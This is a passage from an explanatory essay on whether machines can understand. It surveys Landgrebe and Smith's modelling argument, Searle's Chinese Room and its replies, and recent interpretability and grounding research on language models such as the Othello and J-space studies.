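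Neither result does, because the world is not equally likely to behave in every possible way. People usually wire lamps according to a simple plan, so a learner that expects simple plans will do better than chance with real lamps, though it will do worse with strange ones.

### Modelling a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, claim that mathematics rules out human-level AI however engineers try to build it. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer.

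The weather is a complex system. Small differences in today's air grow into large differences later, so forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular street on an afternoon three months away, even though they know much of the physics. A brain has billions of interacting cells and changes as it learns. People may never be able to write equations that predict exactly what a particular person will do next, but whether the physics of the brain is computable is a separate question.

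In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a reply to the book, the computer scientist William Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith show only that perfect modelling is impossible in practice with current mathematics. They do not show that it is logically impossible, or that nobody could devise another kind of theory. Smith comes close to granting this. He says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." This is a reasonable forecast about what mathematicians will achieve, but it leaves open that the barriers could be overcome.

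Rapaport also argues that a perfect model may be unnecessary, and even unhelpful. This is the stronger objection, because the conclusion follows from the two steps only if a machine must model the brain to match the brain's abilities. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a model of his brain, and FaceNet recognises people without reproducing how people see. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these are narrow skills, whereas general intelligence depends on the whole system. But the difficulty of modelling brains doesn't show that general intelligence can't be matched piece by piece or by some other route, so they would need a separate argument for that.

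Language models soon provided a broader test of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. *In Our Own Image* (2024), which introduces a journal issue about their book, notes that the book appeared only a few months before ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models famous. Nobody has a mathematical model of the brain processes behind conversation, yet language models now converse fluently on almost any subject. They still fall short of people in some ways, so they don't prove that AGI is possible. The argument is more relevant to emulating a particular brain, because emulation needs a model of how that brain works.

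## Searle's Chinese Room and the replies to it

Lucas, van Rooij and colleagues, and Landgrebe and Smith all argued that machines will fail at something people can do. John Searle, an American philosopher who died in 2025, instead argued that even if a computer could answer questions in Chinese as well as any native speaker, it would not understand a word.

### The man in the room

Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although this is never stated in the story. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because its programmers had given it a "script" describing what usually happens in restaurants.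 Some people concluded that the program literally understood the story.

Searle imagined himself in the computer's place, following the program as a set of rules in English. He is alone in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, along with the rules for matching characters in one batch with characters in another. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes, and they tell him which ones to pass back out. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the characters he returns answers.

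Suppose the rules become so good, and he becomes so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories just as well, but he understands those stories and understands nothing of the Chinese ones. Searle concluded that if running the program isn't enough for him to understand Chinese, it isn't enough for any computer either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks.

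The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several precursors to Searle's thought experiment. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained perception. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a person who plays chess by following written instructions and need not know the game. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers around for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Searle's version is more vivid because one person does all the work and can tell us what he understands.

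### Strong AI, weak AI and the numbered argument

Searle called his target *strong AI*, the view that running the right program literally gives a computer a mind. He had no objection to *weak AI*, the view that computer models are useful for studying the mind, as they are for studying the weather. People now often use "strong AI" to mean AGI, which is about performance, but Searle's term is about understanding.

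In a 1984 book he put the argument into numbered steps, and Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gave them again for the readers of Scientific American. In simple terms, they are:

1. Computer programs are formal.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Form alone is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle also put this in terms of *syntax*, the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and *semantics*, what the symbols mean. A program that adds 12 and 30 goes through the same steps whether the numbers count sheep or dollars. A thought, by contrast, is about something, such as sheep. Philosophers call this property *intentionality*, and beliefs, hopes and fears have it as well as intentions.

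David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by reasoning that following a recipe is not enough to make a cake, because recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly. The reasoning fails because, although a recipe on paper is formal, following it is a physical process. So is running a program, in which some voltages cause others.

Searle had already answered this parody by pointing out that the same program can run on silicon chips, on water pipes or, in an example from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If the chips have some power that the stones lack, it doesn't come from the program. His answer is fair, but the chips and the stones still share a pattern of causes and effects, and believers in strong AI think that pattern is what matters.

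The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that form alone is not enough for content. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers at the University of California at San Diego, replied to Searle in the same issue of the magazine with *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). They complained that this premise already carries 90% of the weight of the conclusion, so nobody who believed in strong AI would accept it without proof. They thought the premise might be true, but that Searle could not claim to know it, so he needs the Chinese Room to establish it.

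### What Searle allowed

Searle put no limit on how well a machine might behave. The room's answers are perfect, and his argument depends on that. A system that matched people at every task would be consistent with his view, so his argument can't show that AGI is impossible to build. Building a better program wouldn't refute him either, just as building Deep Blue couldn't refute Mortimer Taube, who denied that a winning program is really playing chess.

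Searle answered "obviously, yes" to the question of whether a machine could think, because human beings are biological machines. He thought an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would also think, and that one with a different chemistry might. In 1990 he added that, for all anyone knew, it might be possible to build a thinking machine out of silicon chips.

Searle held that a machine with a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those by which brains produce minds. He compared this to saying that an electric engine must be as powerful as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. An engineer could not learn from this comparison how to build the engine, and Searle could not say which powers of the brain matter. He thought this was a question for scientists, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

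Searle thought it foolish to expect a program to have a brain's powers merely because it simulates one. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and nobody can digest a pizza by running a program that simulates a stomach. But if one computer simulates another that is adding two numbers, it does produce their sum. Searle would have rejected this example, because he thought that a computer that prints "4" has no idea that the numeral means four, and that only its users interpret it as a number. The rainstorm and the pizza therefore illustrate his view but don't support it, since people who disagree with him think that understanding is more like a sum than like rain.

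### The whole room

Searle's 1980 paper appeared with more than two dozen commentaries, and by the mid-1990s philosophers and scientists had written well over 100 articles about it. The computer scientist Pat Hayes jokingly defined cognitive science as the continuing project of refuting Searle.

Many critics gave what Searle called the *systems reply*. They agreed that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but pointed out that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stores of characters and the scratch paper. They held that the whole system understands Chinese, just as an English speaker understands English even though no single neuron in the speaker's brain does.

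Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, yet he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

That last step is doubtful. Jack Copeland pointed out that part of a person might be able to do something that the person can't. For example, part of the brain may solve difficult equations so that a person can catch a cricket ball, though the person couldn't solve them on paper. Similarly, something in the man's head might understand Chinese without his knowing.

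Searle thought it absurd to say that the system understands Chinese. He argued that the part of him that deals with English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that deals with Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. If any processing of information counted as understanding, he added, his stomach would understand things too. He also complained that his critics' only reason for crediting the system with understanding was that it gave the right answers, when the dispute was about whether right answers are enough.

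Searle was right that the systems reply gives no independent evidence that the system understands. But its defenders don't have to say that every information processor understands. They can deny that a stomach does, since it can't discuss a story. They also don't need to prove that the room understands, because Searle was the one who claimed to have a proof. His proof works only if the man's failure to understand Chinese shows that nothing in the room understands it, and having the man memorise the rulebook doesn't show this.

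### A second mind

Another version of the reply, known as the *virtual mind reply*, is that a running program might create a new mind, and that the understanding belongs to this mind rather than to the man or the whole system. A games console similarly creates characters whose abilities differ from its own. Marvin Minsky and others suggested this reply in 1980.

David Cole developed it by asking what the conversation would be like. Schank's program could answer only a few questions about restaurants, but a program that passed for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle, and his memories and opinions would not affect them. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about what that person understands.

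Cole added that one program might answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language. The Chinese speaker and the Korean speaker would each deny knowing the other's language. Since the same mind can't both know and not know a language, Cole inferred that there would seem to be two minds, neither of which could be identical with the one system that produced both.

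Cole's argument doesn't show that there would be any minds besides Searle's. A novelist can write two characters who contradict each other without bringing any new people into existence. Roger Penrose imagined a version of the room the size of India, with the country's people doing the processing, and found it very implausible that their work would produce a disembodied understanding that none of them noticed. That implausibility doesn't prove that no such understanding would exist. Cole's argument establishes only that asking the man what he understands is the wrong test, but this is enough to block Searle's inference from the man's ignorance.

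### Cameras and arms

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one. Supporters of the *robot reply* therefore suggested putting the computer in a robot with cameras, arms and legs so that, by seeing and handling things, it could learn what words refer to.

Searle answered that anyone who suggests this concedes his case against strong AI, because they make understanding depend on connections with the world as well as on the program. He also argued that the connections wouldn't help. If he were in a room inside the robot, some of the symbols he received might come from its camera, and some of those he sent out might move its legs. He wouldn't know this, and the symbols would still mean nothing to him.

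Searle's first point is correct, given how he defined strong AI. But it matters less than it seems to, because a computer-controlled robot that really understood language would still be remarkable. His second point again depends on what the man in the room knows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that even if a little man passing symbols around is the wrong kind of connection between a robot and a hamburger, some other kind might be right.

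Fodor and several other philosophers think that meaning comes from such connections. A photograph is of Turing because of how light from his face reached the film, even if everybody who sees it mistakes him for somebody else. On this view, a state inside a machine could represent hamburgers because hamburgers reliably cause it, whether or not the machine, or a man inside it, knows that. Searle rejected this account because he thought meaning requires a mind that is at least potentially conscious of it. On his view, connecting a machine to the outside world would not give its states meaning unless the connection also produced consciousness. Nobody has settled which account of meaning is right, so the robot reply remains open.

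### Water pipes

Schank's program worked with sentences and scripts and was not designed to imitate how a brain works. Supporters of the *brain simulator reply* imagined a program that reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker listening to a story. They asked how anyone could deny that the machine understands the story without also denying that the speaker does.

Searle found this an odd suggestion from believers in strong AI, because the appeal of their theory was that one could explain the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined replacing the computer with a man operating a huge set of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and the man looks up in a rulebook which valves to turn. Once he has turned them, the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand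 Chinese, and that it would be absurd to say the two together did. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to produce a mind.

The water pipes are less convincing than the original room. In the room, Searle was in a good position to know that he didn't understand Chinese. With the pipes, he relies on the feeling that plumbing can't understand anything, much as Leibniz relied on the feeling that the parts of a mill can't perceive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out that one could use the same reasoning against brains, which work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing by themselves. Brains do understand things, so this reasoning can't be reliable in general.

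Searle could reply that we know brains have the necessary powers because we have brains and understand things, and that we have no such evidence about pipes. That is true, but it shows only that we don't know whether the pipes understand. To show that they don't, he would have to say which power they lack. Critics can also ask him what would happen if surgeons replaced someone's neurons with chips one at a time, a question that matters for mind uploading too.

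The Churchlands thought that networks modelled on the brain had much better prospects than Schank's kind of program. Searle answered with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit in a neural network. None of them knows Chinese, although together they give the right answers. He also noted that one man working step by step can compute anything that a network computes in parallel. So if running a program is never enough for understanding, running a neural network isn't enough either. But Copeland noted that the gym is even more obviously open to the systems reply, since nobody would expect an individual player to understand what the whole hall was doing.

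### Judging by behaviour

We judge whether other people understand Chinese by what they say and do. According to the *other minds reply*, anyone who accepts this evidence from people should also accept it from a computer. Turing gave essentially the same answer to Geoffrey Jefferson.

Searle thought this objection deserved only a short answer. He was asking what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. If a computation can occur without understanding, then understanding is something more than computation, however we detect it.

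Searle agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would stop once we learned that it was following a program. We credit dogs and monkeys with minds, he argued, both because of how they behave and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

Searle was right to distinguish understanding from the evidence for it, as Shannon and McCarthy had done with their giant table of replies. But his claim that we should stop attributing understanding to a system when we discover its program assumes that a program can't produce understanding. If his main argument fails, the discovery gives us much less reason to change our minds. His standard would also be hard to apply to visitors from another planet who spoke perfect English but had nothing like our biology.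 We would presumably decide that they understood us before examining how their bodies worked.

Some critics add that if a creature without understanding could behave exactly as we do, natural selection could not have favoured understanding over a perfect imitation of it. But evolution may have happened to produce intelligent behaviour through understanding, even if another way exists.

### A rulebook of 700,000 volumes

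Searle's example of a rule was to take a "squiggle-squiggle" sign from one basket and put it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" sign from another. A short list of such rules could not sustain a conversation, so readers who picture only a short list may be judging a far simpler system than the one he asked them to imagine.

A language model gives a better idea of the size. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. Printed at 500 to a page, they would fill 350 million pages, or 700,000 volumes of 500 pages each. To produce each word, the model uses nearly every one of these numbers in a multiplication and an addition, which makes about 350 billion steps of arithmetic. (Strictly, it produces *tokens*, some of which are only parts of words.) If the man in the room took ten seconds over each step and never rested, one word would take him

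350,000,000,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 111,000 years

A twenty-word reply would take him more than two million years. Before starting it, he would have to do about the same amount of work for each word of the question.

Daniel Dennett thought that slowness like this matters in itself, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to act is not intelligent in any practical sense. Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, that would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding, which was Searle's subject, and Searle himself insisted that thinking slowly still counts as thinking.

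The numbers matter more because they make our intuitions about the room less trustworthy. The Churchlands made this point with a parody called the *luminous room*. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In the parody, a critic waves a magnet up and down in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that electricity and magnetism aren't enough to produce it. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but at one wave a second each is about 300,000 kilometres long, which is too long for the eye to detect. To make visible light, the critic would have to wave the magnet about 10¹⁵ times faster. A computer that wrote thirty words a second would do the man's arithmetic about 10¹⁴ times faster than he does.

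Searle's reply to the systems reply suffers most from this. We can easily agree that someone who had memorised a phrasebook of squiggles would not understand Chinese. But someone who had memorised 700,000 volumes of numbers, and did 350 billion sums in his head for every word, would be so unlike any real person that we have little idea what would be going on in his mind. Searle can say that this need only be possible in principle, but his argument also depends on our judging the result correctly, and our experience doesn't prepare us for that.

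The comparison with light doesn't show that the room understands. Maxwell had calculated the speed of his waves and found that it matched the measured speed of light, but nobody has equally strong evidence that understanding is a kind of computation. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They objected that he was treating our ignorance about understanding as if it were knowledge, when only further research could settle the matter.

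### Does anything compute by itself?

Searle's 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* made a separate argument that he thought he should have noticed ten years earlier. He had argued in the Chinese Room that symbols don't carry their own meanings, and he now argued that nothing in physics makes something a symbol in the first place.

A computer chip contains voltages, not ones and zeros. Engineers could count four volts as a one and seven volts as a zero, or the reverse. Searle compared computers to chairs. A chair-shaped rock functions as a chair only if someone treats it as one. A heart, by contrast, pumps blood whatever anybody thinks about it. He concluded that computation is *observer-relative*, so scientists could never discover that the brain is a computer in the way they discovered that the heart is a pump.

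Searle added that on the usual definition everything is a computer. By that definition, he said, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same structure as the program.

The main answer, which Ned Block, Chalmers and John Haugeland all gave in some form, is that running a program involves more than passing through a matching series of states. A real implementation would also have gone through the right steps if its input had been different. Turing's wheel, for example, clicks round between three positions unless a lever holds it still. If it goes through positions 1, 2, 3 and 1, someone could label four successive states of a wall 1, 2, 3 and 1 as well. But the wheel would have stayed where it was if someone had held the lever, and nothing in the wall's labels corresponds to holding the lever.

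Searle accepted that a tighter definition of this kind could probably exclude the wall, but he thought the deeper problem would remain, because somebody still has to treat the machine's states as symbols. He was right that people choose which voltage counts as a one, but the pattern of which voltages cause which others would exist even if nobody had ever looked at the chip. Someone who thinks that minds depend on such a pattern can keep the theory and stop calling the states symbols. The lack of a definition of computation in physics is no objection either, because physics doesn't define predators, and lions hunted zebras before anybody was there to describe it.

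The new argument fits awkwardly with the Chinese Room, which depends on there being a fact about which program the man is running. If there is no such fact apart from somebody's interpretation, strong AI is less false than unclear, as Searle came to think. Neither argument shows a limit on what a machine can do.

### What philosophers think

In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. About 67% of those who answered the question about the Chinese room accepted or leaned towards the view that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and about 18% the opposite view. On another question, about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious.

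The first result shows broad agreement with Searle about the room, but not necessarily about what follows from it. The Churchlands, for example, would be among the 67%, although they rejected his argument.

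## Whether the Chinese Room applies to language models

Searle's Chinese Room argument is that a program could answer perfectly in Chinese without understanding a word. The argument is not a forecast, but in 2014 Armstrong and colleagues drew some testable predictions from the intuitions behind it. At the time, no program could hold a long, open-ended conversation. Language models now can, so it is easier to judge the predictions and to ask how much a language model resembles the room.

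### Two teams in a race

One prediction was that symbolic AI would fail because its supporters credited simple programs with understanding. SHRDLU, an early-1970s program, used symbols with labels such as "red", "block" and "pick up". It could respond sensibly when told to pick up a big red block, but only within the small world its programmer had described. The labels made sense to the programmer, but Searle's argument suggests that they gave the program no grasp of redness. Armstrong and colleagues counted the prediction as correct because researchers had largely abandoned symbolic AI, but said its success supported only Searle's hunch that early designers were missing something.

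They also predicted that philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics might help people design better AI, and judged this prediction correct on the same evidence. That seems generous, since researchers gave up hand-written rules mainly because learning worked better, and philosophers still disagree about the gap.

The boldest prediction was about two teams racing to pass the Turing test, one programming ordinary computers and the other building a machine from brain-like parts. If only the second machine can really understand anything, and faking understanding is harder than having it, then the second team should be more likely to win, provided the teams are otherwise equally matched. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the prediction.

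Computer programs can now pass as people, at least in short conversations. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California at San Diego, asked participants to exchange messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then say which was the person. Participants chose the program 73% of the time when it was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had told to play a certain kind of character. Machines made from living cells are far from being able to do this. In 2022 a team led by the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 nerve cells in a dish had become somewhat better at the video game Pong.

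Although language models are neural networks, they are programs running on ordinary chips, so by Searle's standards their success is a success for computer programs rather than for brain-like hardware. That success is little evidence of which method is easier, because companies have spent far more on ordinary computers than on brain-like hardware.

The success of language models is not evidence against Searle, who assumed from the start that the program would succeed. Predicting that a program without understanding would fail requires the premise that faking understanding is harder than having it. Armstrong and colleagues added that premise, and Searle's argument does not depend on it.

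### Words as points

Searle's rulebook identifies characters by their shapes, whereas a language model begins by turning each word into a point in space, much as FaceNet does with a photograph. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* gives a simple example with two numbers for each animal, for how deadly and how fast it is. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The distance from the rattlesnake to the scorpion is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and to the tiger it is √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3, so on this map the rattlesnake is more like the scorpion.

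A real model uses thousands of numbers for each word. It learns these numbers in training, so nobody decides what each one should measure. "Shoe" and "boot" appear in similar sentences, so their points end up close together and far from "tree". The model then passes the points through dozens of stages, called *layers*, which adjust each word's point based on the words before it. For example, the point for "bank" moves in a different direction after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the numbers from the last layer to score every possible next word.

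Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese Room is persuasive because of how people picture the rulebook. They imagine rules written in advance for unrelated symbols, so that nothing in the book connects "mountain" with "river", and a man who can't tell a question about geography from one about emotions. This was a fair picture of AI in 1980, but it does not fit a language model. Kim concludes only that the old intuition needs new support, not that language models understand. Nonzero goes further and declares Searle's argument dead, because language models connect words with meanings and so have semantics as well as syntax.

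Language models differ less from the original room than they seem to. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker could ask the room to multiply any two numbers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers alone, far too many for a book to list, so a finite rulebook would have to contain a general method of multiplication. Searle's rulebook must therefore have had a lot of structure, even though his description of it doesn't suggest this. But a pocket calculator also contains a method of multiplication, and few people think it understands numbers.

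### Why Searle would be unmoved

Candiotto (2025) concludes in *Argumento da Sala Chinesa revisitado* that Searle would still have denied that language models understand anything. Candiotto bases this on a 2014 essay in which Searle repeated his claim that computation exists only relative to someone who interprets the machine's states, and said the same of a computer's intelligence.

Searle's original argument extends easily to language models. The man in the room could do a model's arithmetic on paper and still not understand Chinese, even though the numbers came from training rather than from a programmer. The distance between the points that represent words is also a formal relation. The point for "shoe" may be near the point for "boot", but Searle would say that nothing in the numbers makes either point about footwear.

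This reply seems right but incomplete. If Searle's argument was sound in 1980, it covers language models too, so Nonzero's claim that their design refutes it is wrong. But the main objection to the argument also still applies, because the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing else in the room understands it. Language models haven't settled that dispute, but researchers can now examine the inner workings of a fluent system.

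### The dictionary, the octopus and the parrot

Newer arguments that language models do not understand language focus on what the models learn from. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it with his example of someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to something outside language, such as what a person sees or does.

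Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who study language and computing, applied a similar idea to language models in 2020. In their *octopus test*, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands and knows no English taps the cable. It is very good at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict how each person will reply. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them.

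The octopus manages small talk. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can pass by replying that this is a cool idea, because she reads a meaning into the words. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn this relation.

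The octopus story combines a claim about performance with one about understanding. The performance claim, that such a system will fail when it needs to say something useful about a new situation, has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, a plea for help with a bear and got useless replies, whereas current models give sensible advice. Their defenders can rightly answer that the tests differ, because the octopus had read only two people's messages and a modern model has read a great deal about bears. But they then have to accept that form can supply much more than the story suggests. Better advice doesn't refute the claim about understanding, because the octopus might give excellent advice and still not know what a bear is.

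In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase *stochastic parrots* in a paper mostly about the costs and biases of very large models. "Stochastic" means random. They described a language model as stitching words together according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". In their account, readers find the text coherent because they are used to looking for a mind behind words.

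People too readily assume there is a mind behind fluent text, so fluency is poor evidence of understanding. But this tendency does not establish how a model produces the text. Predicting the next word well may require a model to keep track of what the text is about, and researchers can test whether it does.

### Where the words could get their meaning

One answer to the dictionary problem is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. People can't see a square root, so they learn what one is from how it relates to multiplication and other numbers. People blind from birth can know from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue. A language model learns far more of these relations than any dictionary contains.

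Relations alone may still leave something out. Suppose a map shows the distances between all the towns in a country but none of their names. Someone with an ordinary map of the country could match the two and name every town, because the pattern of distances is distinctive. But without the ordinary map, they couldn't tell from the pattern which country it represents.

Another answer is that a model's words get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because he relied on others in his community who could tell them apart. Kim describes a 2025 paper in which Emma Borg argues that language models' output is meaningful for a similar reason. However, Borg doubts that it makes sense to say the models themselves understand. A printed encyclopedia also contains meaningful sentences without understanding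 them.

Many models are now connected to the world by more than text. As Nonzero notes, a model can name an apple seen through a phone's camera and suggest desserts. In 2023 Google trained a model called RT-2 on text, images and records of robots' movements. When people told a robot it controlled to pick up the extinct animal, the robot chose a toy dinosaur from the objects on the table. If grounding requires only a reliable connection between words and things, some models have at least a limited form of it. Searle argued that a robot's camera merely supplies more symbols, and he would presumably have said the same of RT-2.

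Jovanović (2026), in *From Chinese Room to Language Models*, defends the Chinese Room argument on different grounds. He thinks the question of syntax and semantics is now too narrow, and that the room lacks understanding partly because it is never corrected by reality in ways that matter. This distinguishes a model that only predicts text from a person who has burned a hand on a stove, but its implications are less clear for a model that writes a program, runs it and revises it when it fails. If a correction matters only when the system feels its consequences, the argument depends on whether the system has experiences.

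### A board that nobody described

Researchers can look for signs of meaning inside a model by reading and changing the numbers it computes as it runs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's discs. The model received each move as an arbitrary symbol, and its training data didn't state that there was a board or which squares were next to each other.

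The researchers then trained a second, much simpler network to work out what was on each square from the first model's internal numbers. It was wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter when it used the internal numbers of an untrained model. Next, they altered the first model's internal numbers to represent a different board. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it had been using this record of the position to choose moves.

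This is good evidence against the idea that a system trained on symbols can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because the moves determine the board completely, whereas text leaves out much of the world. Kim discusses a similar result by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that a model trained only on text had internal numbers recording where places are on the globe. Kim also points out that tracking something isn't the same as understanding it, since a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

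### Spiders, ants and a passage of Spanish

In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published a much more detailed study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find the concepts that a model is in a position to talk about, whether or not it mentions them.

Their method estimates how a tiny change to the numbers in a middle layer would affect the words the model produces, immediately or later in the passage. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get, for each word, a pattern of numbers that generally makes the model more likely to use that word. They call the part of the model's activity that a few of these patterns can account for the *J-space*. It makes up at most a tenth of the variation in any layer.

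They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. One can write the model's numbers at that point as

h = a·v(spider) + b·v(ant) + r

where a and b are the strengths of the two patterns and r is everything else. The researchers swapped a and b and left r alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

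Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. In another test, swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. Such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked least often for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other way, or because the method doesn't properly detect the model's patterns for them.

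The most revealing test used Spanish passages. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the passage was in French and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the country's currency before the euro. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it could still notice a French sentence they had inserted into the text. According to Anthropic, when the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space altogether, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced abilities.

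These results partly support both sides. The sceptics were right that fluency is poor evidence of understanding, because a model can stay fluent after losing much of its ability to reason. But an intact model does more than string likely words together. It can work out that the animal is a spider and then use that fact to answer a question about legs.

The study does not solve the grounding problem, because its method identifies each concept by the words it makes the model likely to use. The spider pattern could be like an entry in Harnad's dictionary, defined only by its links to other words, even if those links are unusually good. Searle could also say that the researchers, not the machine, interpret the pattern as "spider". The researchers did choose the label, but swapping the patterns would change the model's answer whatever anyone called them.

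Anthropic was studying its own product, and independent work on the method is at an early stage. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model anyone can download.

Another Anthropic researcher, Jack Lindsey, tested whether models can report on their own internal states. As Kim describes the experiment, Lindsey added the pattern for a concept such as "telescopes" to a model's internal numbers and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, the most capable model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, well above the rate for random patterns. So its reports sometimes depend on what is happening inside it, unlike those of the man in the room, who can't tell what the questions he is given are about. But a fuel gauge also reports an internal state, and the experiment doesn't show that the model is aware of its state beyond producing the report.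 Other researchers tested 21 openly available models with a different method and found no sign that a model's reports about its own grasp of language were more accurate than another model's predictions.

### Competence and experience

Kim thinks the dispute has lasted so long partly because "understanding" covers several things: having internal states that reflect how the world is organised, having some access to those states, and having experiences. The man in the room has experiences but can't connect the Chinese characters with anything. Language models have some internal states that reflect how the world is organised and a little access to them, but nobody knows whether they have experiences.

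If understanding means competence, it comes in degrees, and observation can settle much of the question of whether language models have it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews evidence that these models solve tasks once thought to require humanlike cognition, along with failures that show how much they differ from people. In one well-known failure, a model could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it could not name her son. A person who understood the first fact would hardly miss the second. Mistakes like this show gaps in a model's competence, but they don't show that it has none.

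If understanding requires experience, these experiments settle much less. It is unclear whether Searle's argument was about understanding or experience. According to Nonzero, his 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, but by 2010 he was describing his argument as one about consciousness. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) interprets the argument as being about the subjective side of thought, and connects it with the problem of how anyone knows that other people have minds. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

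The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory that inspired the Anthropic study, are less cautious. In their theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they argue that consciousness is nothing more than this, so a machine could have it. They find many similarities between the J-space and the brain's system, but also important differences. Claude has no body, keeps no lasting memory of a conversation, and doesn't go on thinking when nobody is using it. They discussed drafts with the Anthropic team, and Dehaene used Claude to help write the first version of their commentary.

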